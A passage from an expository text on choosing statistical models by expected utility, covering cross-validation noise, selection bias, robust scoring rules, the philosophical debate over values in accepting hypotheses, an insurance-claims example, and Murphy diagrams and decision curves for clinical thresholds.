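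Penalties like those in AIC and WAIC would not suit the clinic because they require a smooth utility, and the clinic's loss jumps when a predicted risk crosses the threshold.

The jump also makes cross-validation noisy. For type D patients, leave-one-out gives the correct loss of 0.16 on average. But in 30% of samples, exactly two of the ten patients are sick. Leaving out a sick patient then lowers the estimated risk to 1/9, so the clinic would wrongly leave that patient untreated. Leaving out a healthy patient raises the estimate to 2/9, so the clinic would treat that patient needlessly. All ten decisions are wrong, and the estimated loss is 0.32, twice the correct figure.

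### How many patients the clinic needs

To compare two models, the analyst calculates the difference in utility for each observation, d_i = u_{1,i} − u_{2,i}, and averages the differences to get d̄. The standard error of this average is

SE(d̄) = √[ Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Working with differences accounts for the fact that some patients are hard to predict under either model. When the clinic compares M_1 and M_2 by the log score, this cuts the variance from 0.376, the sum of the two models' separate variances, to 0.139. With the clinic's own loss at c = 0.2, it barely changes the variance.

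The expected difference equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × (standard deviation of d_i / mean of d_i)²

At c = 0.2, M_2's average advantage is 0.05 per patient and the standard deviation is 0.218, so n is 76. With that many patients, M_2 has the advantage in about 97% of samples. With the log score, n is about 30,000, as in the earlier simulation.

Comparing the models by log score takes so many patients because M_1's better predictions for type B nearly cancel its worse ones for type A, while every patient adds noise. The clinic's loss involves no such cancellation, because both models lead to the same treatment for type B, which makes the difference in loss exactly zero for those patients, and M_2 has the better policy for type A.

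The log score can also distinguish the models with fewer patients than the clinic's loss. Suppose type A makes up only 1% of patients. The models' recommendations then match for the other 99%, and distinguishing the models takes about 4,000 patients with the clinic's loss but about 100 with the log score. The clinic could save effort by studying only type A patients, for whom the recommendations differ. The loss differs between the models by 0.10 for each of these patients, so 36 of them would be enough.

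Telling models apart by expected utility can also take a lot of data when most of the loss comes from a rare outcome. Suppose the hospital's weekly demand for beds is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An emergency ward costs 1 unit a week and prevents a loss of 200 in any week when demand exceeds 125. This happens in 0.62% of weeks, so the ward prevents an average loss of 1.24 units a week, which is more than it costs. The hospital would open the ward if it used a model with the correct distribution, but not if it used one with a mean of 95, which puts the chance of such a week at 0.13%.

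| Comparison | Data needed with the user's utility | Data needed with the log score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, types equally common | 76 patients | 30,000 patients |
| Clinic, type A only 1% | 4,000 patients | 100 patients |
| Hospital's emergency ward | 17,000 weeks | 64 weeks |

For the hospital, the log score needs fewer weeks of data because every week's demand is evidence about the mean, whereas having no ward causes a loss only in the rare weeks when demand exceeds 125.

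### When the standard error is wrong

In 72% of years, weekly demand would never exceed 125, and the ward would appear to waste exactly 1 unit every week. Since the weekly differences would all be the same, their standard error would be zero, and the hospital would seem to have proved a false conclusion. In *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari describes a similar case in which a survey finds hundreds of healthy people and nobody with a rare disease. He would not use such data to represent future observations without adding stronger information from a model.

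The standard error can also mislead in less extreme cases. The tests in cross-validation are not independent, because each observation also helps to fit the models tested on the others. As a result, no variance formula is unbiased for every model and data set. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) examined how much this matters for the log score in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each of several regression problems, with between 16 and 1,024 observations, and compared the estimated differences between models with the true ones.

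The standard error of the estimated difference between two models was usually adequate when one model was clearly better and the sample was large. It was often too small when the models made similar predictions or when there were fewer than about 100 observations. If the extra variable in the larger model had no effect, the errors stayed skewed no matter how large the sample was. A single extreme outlier could also bias the estimated difference, so Sivula and colleagues advise analysts to check and improve their models before comparing them.

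Sivula and colleagues find the problem with similar models less worrying, because an analyst is unlikely to lose much predictive performance whichever one she selects. This is reasonable for the log score but doesn't always hold for a utility with a threshold. If two models give risks of 0.19 and 0.21, a clinic with c = 0.2 will treat patients under the second model but not the first. If the true risk is 0.60, the wrong choice loses 0.40 in utility per patient. They expect other smooth scoring rules to behave like the log score, but they did not test a loss like the clinic's.

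### The best of many estimates

An analyst who compares many models and picks the one with the highest estimated utility tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, even if each model's estimate is right on average. Statisticians call this overestimation selection-induced bias.

Suppose the clinic tests several models that all have a true expected loss of 0.08. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is roughly what 100 patients would give.

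| Models tested | Average estimated loss of the apparent best | Its true expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.080 |

With 100 models, the winner appears to cut the loss by more than half, but it is no better than the others. Choosing it here harms the clinic only by giving it false expectations. If some models were worse than others, noise could also lead the clinic to choose a worse one.

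McLatchie and Vehtari estimate how large an advantage chance alone would produce. If K models are all as good as a baseline, the largest apparent advantage among them should be about

S_K × σ̂, where S_K = Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so S_K is 1.64 for 10 models and 2.58 for 100. The analyst estimates σ̂ from the spread of the apparent advantages above their median. If the best model's advantage is smaller than S_K × σ̂, McLatchie and Vehtari treat the models as equivalent and recommend averaging them instead of selecting one. A clinic with 100 models and an existing practice that loses 0.08 would therefore want the best model to appear more than about 0.052 better.

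A simulation with 100 observations compared a baseline model that had no variables with models that each used one variable. At most one variable had any real effect. When only one model was compared with the baseline, the bias was negligible. With 100 models, selecting the one with the highest score was unsafe unless the variable with a real effect explained at least about 9% of the variation in the outcome.

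The bias builds up in forward search, which adds one variable at a time and keeps whichever improves the score most. McLatchie and Vehtari correct each step. If the apparent gain is smaller than S_K × σ̂, they subtract 1.5 × S_K × σ̂ from it. They then add up the corrected gains and choose the model size with the highest total. The factor of 1.5 is a rough guess based on a single published example, but the number of variables chosen probably doesn't depend on it much, because any factor of at least 1 turns a gain smaller than S_K × σ̂ into a loss.

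On four real data sets, the corrected search chose smaller models than a search that stopped at the highest cross-validation score, and those models predicted better. Its results were close to those of projection, which McLatchie and Vehtari still recommend trying first. The correction sometimes removed too little of the bias, particularly when there were as many variables as observations, and on one data set it removed too much. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models that share most of their variables. Analysts can avoid that assumption by repeating the whole search inside each round of cross-validation, but this can take far longer than the original search, which may already take hours.

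### Comparing methods of selection

In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, Juho Piironen and Aki Vehtari measured how much noisy selection worsens predictions. They simulated data with 100 variables, 15 of which affected the outcome, and used ten methods to select variables. They calculated each chosen model's log score on 1,000 new observations.

With only 100 observations, cross-validation, WAIC and DIC chose models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. With 400 observations, they did reasonably well. The most probable model and the median probability model did better with little data, and projection from the model average was the most reliable. None of the methods found a model that predicted better on average than the model average.

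The simulation favours averaging, because the true model was one of the candidates. But Piironen and Vehtari got similar results on five real data sets, including two cancer data sets with about 60 patients or fewer and more than 1,500 variables. On the cancer data, the median probability model did badly because hardly any variable had an inclusion probability of at least one half. These results concern searches among huge numbers of models, so they give no reason to distrust cross-validation for choosing between two or three.

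Cross-validation also worked well when Piironen and Vehtari used it only to decide how many variables to keep, after ordering the variables by projection. With 100 variables, this means comparing 101 models instead of the roughly 5,000 in a full forward search. Neighbouring models in the sequence are also very similar, which makes cross-validation less likely to select one whose score is high only by chance.

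### Selecting with a smoother score

A decision maker who knows her utility might still select a better model by using a score that is less noisy than an estimate of her expected utility. As Piironen and Vehtari explain, selection only requires better models to get higher estimates, so a score that is wrong by the same amount for every model still ranks them correctly. A biased score that varies little can therefore select better models than an unbiased one that varies a lot.

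For the hospital's emergency ward, the log score can usually identify the model with the correct mean after 64 weeks, while the hospital's own utility would take more than three centuries. Research on fitting parameters also gives some support for using the log score. Elmachtoub and colleagues found that, when the model was correct, choosing parameters to maximise the probability of the data led to better decisions than choosing them to optimise the decisions directly.

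But a substitute score is useful only if it ranks the models in the same order as the utility. Suppose the hospital had two other models of demand, one with the correct mean of 100 but a standard deviation of 8, and another with a mean of 104 and the correct standard deviation of 10. The first has the better expected log score, by 0.022, but gives only a 0.09% chance of demand exceeding 125, so the hospital would not open the ward. The second would lead it to open the ward, which is the better decision, but if the hospital chose by log score, more data would make it more confident in the first.

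The clinic faces the same risk when type A makes up 1% of patients. After only about 100 patients, the log score favours M_1, but M_2 is the better choice at c = 0.2. Suppose instead that one model were right about both types and its rival had M_1's error for type A and M_2's error for type B. The log score would again favour one model after about 100 patients, but this time it would be the better model. The clinic can't tell from the log score alone which case it is in.

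The evidence for replacing a known utility with a smoother score when selecting models is therefore mostly indirect. Piironen and Vehtari used the log score to judge the selected models, so their experiments do not show whether the log score selects well for a different utility. A direct test would use small samples to select models, once by a known utility and once by a smoother score, and compare the utility of the resulting decisions on new data.

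Another way to reduce noise is to keep the utility and use a belief model for the outcomes. After 64 weeks, the hospital will probably have had no week above 125, so it can learn very little from counting such weeks. If it assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, it can estimate the mean to within about 1.25 beds. That puts the chance of exceeding 125 at roughly 0.4% to 0.9%, and the ward is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.5%. The hospital still can't be sure whether the ward is worthwhile, but it is estimating the probability that its decision depends on. The drawback is that the estimate relies on the normal distribution being accurate far from the mean, where the hospital has almost no data to check it.

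A reasonable compromise for the clinic would be to use the log score to discard models that predict badly everywhere, then compare the rest using its own loss. The comparison would focus on patients for whom the remaining models lead to different treatments.

### Limiting the effect of outliers

The log score adds its own noise. If one model gives an outcome a density of 0.000001 and another gives it 0.01, that single observation changes the difference in their total scores by 9.2, so a few such observations can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

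In *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, Jongwoo Choi, Neil Spencer and Dipak Dey propose replacing the log score with a Bregman score, one of a family of proper scoring rules that includes the log score. They concentrate on

S_β(p, y) = p(y)^{β−1}/(β − 1) − (1/β) ∫ p(t)^β dt

where p is the predictive density and y is the outcome. As β approaches 1, differences in this score approach differences in the log score. When β is above 1, the first term cannot fall below zero however improbable the outcome, so no single observation can have an unlimited effect. At β = 2, the outcome in the example would change the first term by only about 0.01. The integral keeps the score proper by penalising forecasts that concentrate too much density in one place.

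Choi and colleagues use the same score to update each model's parameters, as Loaiza-Maya and colleagues did with their scores, and then to compare the models by leave-one-out cross-validation. They prove that, under certain conditions, this eventually selects the candidate closest to the real process by that score. An analyst who updates with one score and compares models with another may select a model that is not the closest by either.

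In the first simulation, 80% of observations came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest came from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. One candidate model was a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and a standard deviation of 1. The other allowed for extreme values but had its centre fixed at 3. As the sample grew, the log score increasingly selected the model centred at 3, while a β of 1.1 increasingly selected the one with the adjustable mean.

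The preferred model also changed in two applications. For 85 measurements of how fast a bacterium grows at different temperatures, the log score favoured a curve made of two straight lines by 16.1, with a standard error of 7.7. Every tested β above 1 favoured a smooth curve instead. The three most influential observations accounted for 21% of the total absolute difference between the models under the log score, compared with 5.3% at β = 2.

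The other application concerned the positions of 625 cuts and other marks on five shoe soles, which forensic scientists use to match a shoe to a print. Two of the models assumed that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground or right next to those areas, but one mark was elsewhere. Under the log score, that mark accounted for most of the absolute difference between the two leading models, and the model without the assumption scored higher. With β above 1, the model with the assumption scored higher because it predicted nearly all the other marks better.

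These examples show that a few observations can decide a comparison, but they don't show that the newly preferred model is more useful. In the simulation, about 15% of outcomes are more than 3 units from zero, while a normal model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives such outcomes a probability of 0.3%. Selecting that model makes sense if the extreme values are recording errors. If they are real and have serious consequences, such as weeks with too few beds, the score reduces the influence of the outcomes that matter most to the decision.

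The user also has to choose β, and there is no established rule for choosing it. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the ranking for several values of β, including the one that corresponds to the log score, and treating any change in the ranking as a sign that the choice of score matters. They also advise caution with the standard errors in small samples, because statisticians have studied these errors much less than those for the log score. The integral can be difficult to calculate when each outcome consists of many numbers.

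## Why might no utility be available, and what can replace it?

The clinic could compare its models by expected utility because it had settled on a value for c, the loss from needless treatment. Many analysts have no such value, and what they should do instead depends on why they lack it.

Sometimes the relative harm of errors is just hard to measure. A clinic may be sure that missing a cancer is worse than performing an unnecessary biopsy, but not know whether it is four times as bad or twenty. A utility is still appropriate because the clinic has to decide whom to treat, but working one out takes interviews and time. A rough answer may be enough. The clinic's M_1 and M_2 lead to the same treatments at any c between 0.25 and 0.40, so the clinic needs no more precision if it knows that c is in that range.

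In other cases, the people affected know what they want but disagree. Each party in the pneumonia study could have stated a utility, so the difficulty was choosing whose to use. If a regulator has the authority to decide, the analyst can use the regulator's utility. If nobody has that authority, a single utility is inappropriate, because picking one party's or averaging them all would settle a political question the analyst wasn't asked to decide. She can still calculate a result for each party.

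The future users may also be unknown, as when an agency publishes one forecast for everybody. Guessing their utilities would favor some users over others.

Finally, a researcher may want to know something without planning to act on it. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether using a utility is appropriate in that case.

### Does accepting a hypothesis require a utility?

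The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make value judgments because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples are a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. By the same reasoning that gave the clinic its treatment threshold, if wrongly accepting the buckles is 4 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting them, an 80% probability that they are sound is enough to accept them. If the ratio for the drug is 9,999, the probability that it is safe has to exceed 99.99%.

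Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values*, traces the term to Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepts that Rudner's conclusion follows from his premise but rejects the premise. Consider the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify a use for the vaccine, so the harm from wrongly accepting it is undefined until somebody names one. Suppose the probability that the batch is safe is 99.9%. A physician who wants to inoculate children needs 99.99%, and a veterinarian who wants to inoculate pet monkeys needs 99%, so only the veterinarian should use the vaccine. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis for everybody, she misleads the physician, and if she rejects it, she misleads the veterinarian.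 Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report probabilities and let each user apply her own utility. The lack of a single utility that suits every user is a worse problem for general scientific laws, because people rely on them in many different decisions.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires judging whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answers that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities, or any other hypotheses, but he counts the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also concedes that his account looks nothing like ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's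 equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

As Rudner states it, the objection seems weak. The cook can believe that an egg is rotten with probability 8.4%, and act on that belief, without accepting a second hypothesis that 8.4% is the correct figure. But a stronger version of the objection directly concerns model choice. The 8.4% came from averaging M_1 and M_2. A statistician who had dismissed M_2 as a needless complication would have reported 5%, and the cook would have used the bowl. The statistician's choice of models would have affected the omelet, even though she reported only a probability.

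She could reduce this influence by reporting the 5%, the 20% and the 8.4% with the assumptions behind each, but she can't remove it. She has to stop adding models at some point, and it is reasonable to stop later for a vaccine than for an omelet. So Jeffrey seems right that no single utility should determine what a scientist tells everyone, and Rudner seems right that the stakes affect how carefully she should work before telling them anything.

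### Conclusions and decisions

Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the statistics of experiments, objected to bringing decisions into science at all. Error Statistics' *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction, with replies by Neyman and E.S. Pearson* (2022) reproduces the summary of his 1955 attack. Fisher complained that mathematicians were reinterpreting significance tests as acceptance procedures, the rules a factory uses to pass or reject a batch of goods. He thought the people doing this had no personal contact with the natural sciences.

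Fisher's main target was Jerzy Neyman, who with Egon Pearson had developed a theory of tests based on the rates of two kinds of error. Neyman's *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) traces the idea that faulty judgements carry a loss back to Pierre-Simon Laplace and Carl Friedrich Gauss, long before modern quality control. Neyman also found decisions in the work of Fisher's own school. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates recommended farm trials that tested several fertilisers at once. The analyst would first test for interactions, meaning that the effect of one fertiliser depends on the amount of another, and if none were significant, would judge each fertiliser by its average effect.

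The choice is between a model with interactions and one without. Neyman points out that an analyst who chooses the simpler model acts as if there were no interactions, although Yates had written that they are rarely certain to be negligible. The early trials repeated each combination of treatments three times or fewer. If the true interaction is twice its standard error with three repetitions, a 5% significance test misses it about 48% of the time. With six repetitions, a number that Fisher later considered, the test misses the same interaction about 19% of the time. A farmer who follows the simpler model bears the loss from those misses. Fisher could fairly say that reporting a test result is different from acting on it, but dropping the interaction is an action, and the resulting loss depends on what the farmer does next.

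The American statistician John Tukey drew a more careful distinction between decisions and conclusions in a talk published in 1960. Lakens (2022) explains in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* that Tukey took a decision to mean that somebody will "act for the present as if" something were true. A conclusion is a statement that researchers will keep relying on until they find strong evidence against it. Tukey wanted a separate theory of conclusions to complement decision theory.

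*The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) distinguishes deciding *to* do something from deciding *that* something is true or well supported. In one example, a lamp manufacturer sells a batch if fewer than three lamps in a sample of 25 are defective. The manufacturer considers a batch good if 4% of its lamps are defective and bad if 10% are. A good batch passes 92% of the time, but a bad one passes 54% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds that a batch is good by only 1.7. This is weak evidence, but the manufacturer may still be right to sell the batch if refunds are cheap and discarding good lamps is expensive.

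Birnbaum contrasts this with a geneticist who reports that two genes lie on the same chromosome. Following Tukey, he holds that besides having strong statistical evidence, the researcher must judge whether the statistical model represents the experiment adequately and whether the conclusion fits what else is known. The same requirements apply to anyone who claims that a model describes a real mechanism. A posterior probability of 99% doesn't meet them, because the calculation takes the list of models as given.

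A decision theorist could reply that adopting a conclusion is also an action, and a very harmful one if the conclusion is wrong, because other researchers will have built on it. If a false conclusion is 19 times as harmful as a missed one, researchers should adopt a conclusion only when its probability is above 95%. This rule is coherent, but researchers would have to make up the 19, because they can't list the future research that will depend on the conclusion. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, by contrast, finds Tukey's distinction between conclusions and decisions clear as a description but not clear enough to indicate which methods to use for each purpose.

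Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, raises the separate objection that decision theory starts from a list of possible decisions, whereas much of the work of inference is finding out what kinds of statement are useful to make and exactly what they mean. This objection is weaker once an analyst has written down her candidate models, because the list then exists. It is stronger earlier, while she is still working out what the candidates should be.

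### Reporting beliefs as a decision

In 1979, José Bernardo answered the objection from pure inference by arguing that even a scientist with no practical aim faces a decision problem, in which the action is choosing a distribution to report. Her utility is the log score of that distribution. Because the log score is proper, she maximizes her expected utility by reporting her actual beliefs.

The argument shows that inference fits into the framework of decision theory, but it is less successful as a way to supply a missing utility. Under every proper scoring rule, a scientist maximizes her expected score by reporting her beliefs, so if she can report them, it makes no difference which rule she adopts. The choice matters only when she must report something else, such as the predictions of a single model. The best model to report can then depend on the scoring rule, and she needs a reason to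 prefer the log score.

Bernardo's reason, that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened, doesn't suit every purpose. Suppose two forecasts of next month's sales both give 20 a probability of 0.3, but one puts the rest on 21 and the other puts it on 200. If sales turn out to be 20, the log score rates the forecasts equally. Equal scores are reasonable if the possible answers are rival theories with no natural order, because no wrong theory is closer to the truth than another. They are much less reasonable for sales, where anyone ordering stock would prefer the first forecast. When there are only two possible answers, such as sick and healthy, the requirement doesn't narrow the choice of score at all, because the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other.

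The log score is therefore a reasonable utility for someone who wants to know which of several theories is true, but it is harder to justify as the utility of everyone who uses a forecast.

### Choosing a default

An analyst without a utility usually knows at least roughly what the models are for, and that is enough to rule out some criteria.

If the aim is to identify a mechanism, she can calculate posterior model probabilities. Knuth, Habeck and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, recommend comparing theories by their posterior odds, and show how these depend on the theories' priors. Suppose M_0 has no adjustable parameters and M_1 has one, with a flat prior over a range of width Δ. If the data are compatible only with values in a range of width δ, then approximately

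Bayes factor for M_1 = (best fit of M_1 / fit of M_0) × δ/Δ

where "fit" means the probability of the data, with M_1's parameter at its best value. Knuth and colleagues call δ/Δ the Occam factor, because it penalises a theory for allowing possibilities that did not occur. Making the range ten times as wide therefore divides the Bayes factor by ten, just as widening a normal prior did to a model's odds in model averaging.

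Posterior probabilities are therefore a sensible default only if the priors express what each theory implies. They also compare only the theories on the list. Reporting the probabilities requires no utility, but selecting the most probable theory again assumes the zero-one utility.

If the aim is forecasting, a predictive score on new data is a better default, and the analyst can choose one that matches how people will use the forecast. Squared or absolute error suits readers who need a single number. The log score suits readers who might use any part of the distribution. A score that emphasizes extreme outcomes suits people who plan for floods or financial losses. Using any of these scores assumes that future data will resemble the test data, and each score weights errors in its own way. If the analyst knows something about how much different errors would harm users, even just a range, she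 can usually do better than these defaults.

Often the analyst doesn't have to choose one model, and can instead publish the average of the models or list each model's predictions with the model's probability, as Jeffrey would recommend. This avoids imposing a utility on readers, but it assumes that they have one and can do the calculation themselves. A cook who reads that the risk is 5% under one model and 20% under another, with an average of 8.4%, has everything needed to decide whether to use the saucer. But a busy doctor may ignore a table of nine models. The analyst also still chooses which models to include, and an average of bad models can be as misleading as any one of them.

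Cox gives a good reason to begin with a general-purpose analysis even when the final aim is a decision. Opinions about losses are often subjective, so it helps to establish first what the data show. Sometimes the data help little with the decision, and sometimes they favour one answer so strongly that only people with extreme opinions or unusual losses could still be in doubt, as in the insurance study by Brown and Buckley.

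### Comparing models of insurance claims

Brown and Buckley use posterior model probabilities and DIC to choose among their models without specifying a utility. They ask which model explains the data, which best predicts future observations, and which best describes the process behind the data.

Their data come from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people injured at work, and cover 25 types of occupation in ten US states over seven years. For each state, occupation and year, the loss ratio is the number of claims for permanent partial disability divided by the exposure, a measure of total payroll adjusted for inflation. One occupation had no exposure, so they removed it. They fitted the models to the first six years and set aside the seventh to test the predictions.

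In the largest model, the loss ratio R for state i, occupation j and year t follows a normal distribution:

R_ijt ~ Normal(μ + α_i + β_j, 1/(σE_ijt))

Here μ is a baseline, α_i is the effect of the state, and β_j is the effect of the occupation. E_ijt is the exposure and σ sets the overall precision, so the ratio varies less where the payroll is large. M_1 includes both effects, M_2 leaves out occupation, and M_3 leaves out the state.

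Brown and Buckley calculated the posterior probabilities with an algorithm that moves among the models and their parameter values, spending time in each model in proportion to its probability. M_1 was so much more probable than the other models that the algorithm would almost never have visited them. To make it visit them, they gave M_1 a prior probability e³³⁴ times smaller than M_2's and e²⁰⁶ times smaller than M_3's. M_1 still ended up with a posterior probability of 31%, compared with 36% for M_2 and 33% for M_3. Correcting for the unequal priors gives the Bayes factors in the table. Lower DIC values are better.

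| Model | Effects included | Parameters | DIC | Logarithm of the Bayes factor for M_1 over this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | State and occupation | 34 | −2,653 | – |
| M_2 | State | 11 | −1,632 | 334 |
| M_3 | Occupation | 25 | −2,089 | 206 |

If the three models start with equal probabilities, M_1's posterior probability is almost exactly 1. DIC also puts M_1 first, M_3 second and M_2 last.

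M_1 might have won simply because it has the most parameters. To check, Brown and Buckley simulated data from each model and reran the algorithm. It gave a probability of 1 to whichever model had produced the data, including the two smaller ones. This is good evidence that the algorithm works and doesn't automatically favour large models. But in each simulation the true model was one of the candidates, which may not hold for real claims.

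The agreement between the criteria is informative because their penalties are very different. Adding the state effects to M_3 takes nine more parameters and raises the log-likelihood by about 291. On the same scale, the penalty for those parameters is about 9 under DIC and about 85 under the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor's penalty is larger because Brown and Buckley used very wide priors, under which a state could plausibly change the loss ratio by 30 or more in either direction. The actual differences between states are about 0.1 or less. If the state effects had raised the log-likelihood by only 40, DIC would have favored including them and the Bayes factor would have favored leaving them out. The actual improvement of 291 is much larger than either penalty, and the priors for the state effects would have to be billions of times wider to reverse the result.

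So an insurer can be confident that both state and occupation help explain these claims, whichever of the two penalties it prefers. The two criteria aren't independent evidence, though, since both use the same six years of data and the same normal distributions. Their agreement also doesn't show that M_1 is adequate. All three models assume that an occupation's effect is the same in every state, the kind of assumption Neyman criticised in the farm trials. If mining were unusually dangerous in one state, none of the models could represent it, and neither criterion would reveal the problem.

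Brown and Buckley do not assume that one of the candidates is true, so M_1's probability near 1 means only that it has far more support than the other two.

A utility might not have been hard to specify in this case. Brown and Buckley begin their paper by predicting future loss ratios to minimize expected squared error, which is already a usable criterion for a utility and would probably have led to the same choice. According to their estimates, the loss ratio for one occupation is about 0.05 in the first state and 0.15 in the eighth. M_3 predicts the same ratio for both, so it must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. An insurer that used it to set premiums would charge too little in the eighth state, too much in the first, or both. The choice would matter much less to an insurer that had to charge the same rate everywhere.

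An insurer that is more worried about underestimating claims than overestimating them would base its premiums on a high percentile of the loss ratio instead of its mean. That percentile depends on the shape and spread of the distribution. All three models make the same assumptions about these, so comparing the models can't test those assumptions. The seventh year of data could have tested them, but the paper reports no result from it.

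## Can models be compared for many possible decisions at once?

People often know what kind of decision a model will be used for without knowing how much harm its errors will do. Suppose a company has to supply many clinics with either M_1 or M_2. Each clinic will face the same treatment decision as the original clinic, but with its own value of c, the loss from needless treatment. The company shares the original clinic's beliefs, so it thinks that M_1 is wrong only about type A (25% instead of 10%) and M_2 only about type B (40% instead of 60%). But it doesn't know the clinics' values of c.

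The company can average the loss over the possible values of c, look for a model that is at least as good as the others at every value, or limit the harm done to the worst-affected clinic.

### Averaging over the costs

If a patient's predicted risk is p, clinics with c below p will treat the patient and the others will not. Averaging their losses with weights w(c) gives

penalty if the patient is healthy = ∫₀^p c w(c) dc

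penalty if the patient is sick = ∫_p^1 (1 − c) w(c) dc

This weighted average is a proper score because every clinic's expected loss is smallest when p is the believed probability. Conversely, Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of this kind. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues credit this result jointly to Schervish and to Shuford and others, whose 1966 work gave the log score's weights.

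Setting w(c) to 2 for every c makes the two penalties p² and (1 − p)². These penalties are the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with sickness coded as 1 and health as 0. Ranking models by the Brier score therefore gives equal weight to every c between 0 and 1.

M_1 leads to the wrong treatment only for type A, when c is between 0.10 and 0.25, and the excess loss is then c − 0.10. With equal weights, the total is

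2 ∫ (c − 0.10) dc from 0.10 to 0.25 = 0.15² = 0.0225

The same calculation for M_2's error about type B gives 0.20², or 0.04. The table shows the results for other weights. Each row has its own scale, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Score | Weight on c | Excess loss of M_1 for type A | Excess loss of M_2 for type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 0.0225 | 0.040 |
| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.072 | 0.081 |
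| Accuracy | All at c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Low values of c emphasised | 110c(1 − c)⁹ | 0.033 | 0.004 |

The first three scores favour M_1, and the last favours M_2 by a wide margin. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the last set of weights for decisions in which a missed case is usually much worse than a false alarm. Half the weight is on values of c below 0.148, where a missed case is at least 5.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

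They call the weights behind the other three scores "pathological". Accuracy treats both errors as equally harmful, the Brier score gives every value of c the same weight, and the log score gives unlimited weight to values of c near 0 and 1, where one of the errors does almost no harm compared with the other. The criticism of the log score matters more for some models than for others. M_1 and M_2 lead to the same treatments whenever c is below 0.10 or above 0.60, so the log score's extreme weights don't affect the comparison between them. But if a model gives a risk of 0.01% to patients whose true risk is 10%, about three quarters of its excess log score comes from values of c below 0.01, which suit only clinics that consider a missed case at least 99 times as harmful as needless treatment.

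Averaging over c is appropriate when each clinic knows its own c by the time it treats anyone. A clinic that is still unsure of c when it has to act needs only its average value of c, because its loss is proportional to c for needless treatment and to 1 − c for a missed case. With the weights in the table's last row, that average is 1/6, so the clinic would treat anyone with a risk above 16.7%, and M_2 would be the better model.

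### Plotting the loss at every cost

The company can avoid choosing weights by plotting each model's expected loss against c. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram. If one model's loss is no higher than another's at every c, it dominates the other and is at least as good under every proper score.

Averaged over the two types of patient, M_1's excess loss rises from zero at c = 0.10 to 0.075 at c = 0.25, then drops back to zero. M_2's excess loss jumps to 0.10 at c = 0.40 and falls to zero at c = 0.60. Neither model dominates the other, but the plot shows that M_2 is at least as good whenever c is below 0.40. The company can therefore choose M_2 if it knows only that every clinic considers a missed case more than one and a half times as harmful as needless treatment.

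Without knowing anything about c, the company can also rule out the earlier model that gives everybody a risk of 35%. For type A, M_1's 25% is between the believed risk and 35%, so any clinic that M_1 leads to the wrong treatment would make the same mistake with the 35% model. For type B, M_1 is right. M_1 therefore dominates the 35% model, and so does M_2 for similar reasons. Ehm and colleagues prove more generally that if two forecasts are wrong in the same direction, the one closer to the right answer dominates.

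Checking for dominance takes little computation. As c moves between two neighbouring predictions, no patient's treatment changes, so each model's loss is a straight line in c. The analyst only has to compare the models at the ends of these lines.

Doctors often use a version of the same plot called a decision curve, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It shows the net benefit of a model:

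net benefit = (share of patients correctly treated) − (share needlessly treated) × c/(1 − c)

Net benefit equals the share of patients who are sick minus the expected loss divided by 1 − c, so at any c it ranks models in the same order as the expected loss. At c = 0.2, the net benefit is 0.1875 for M_1 and 0.25 for M_2. Choosing M_2 is as good as finding about six more sick patients per hundred patients without treating any more healthy ones, which is probably easier for a doctor to judge than a 0.05 difference in expected loss.

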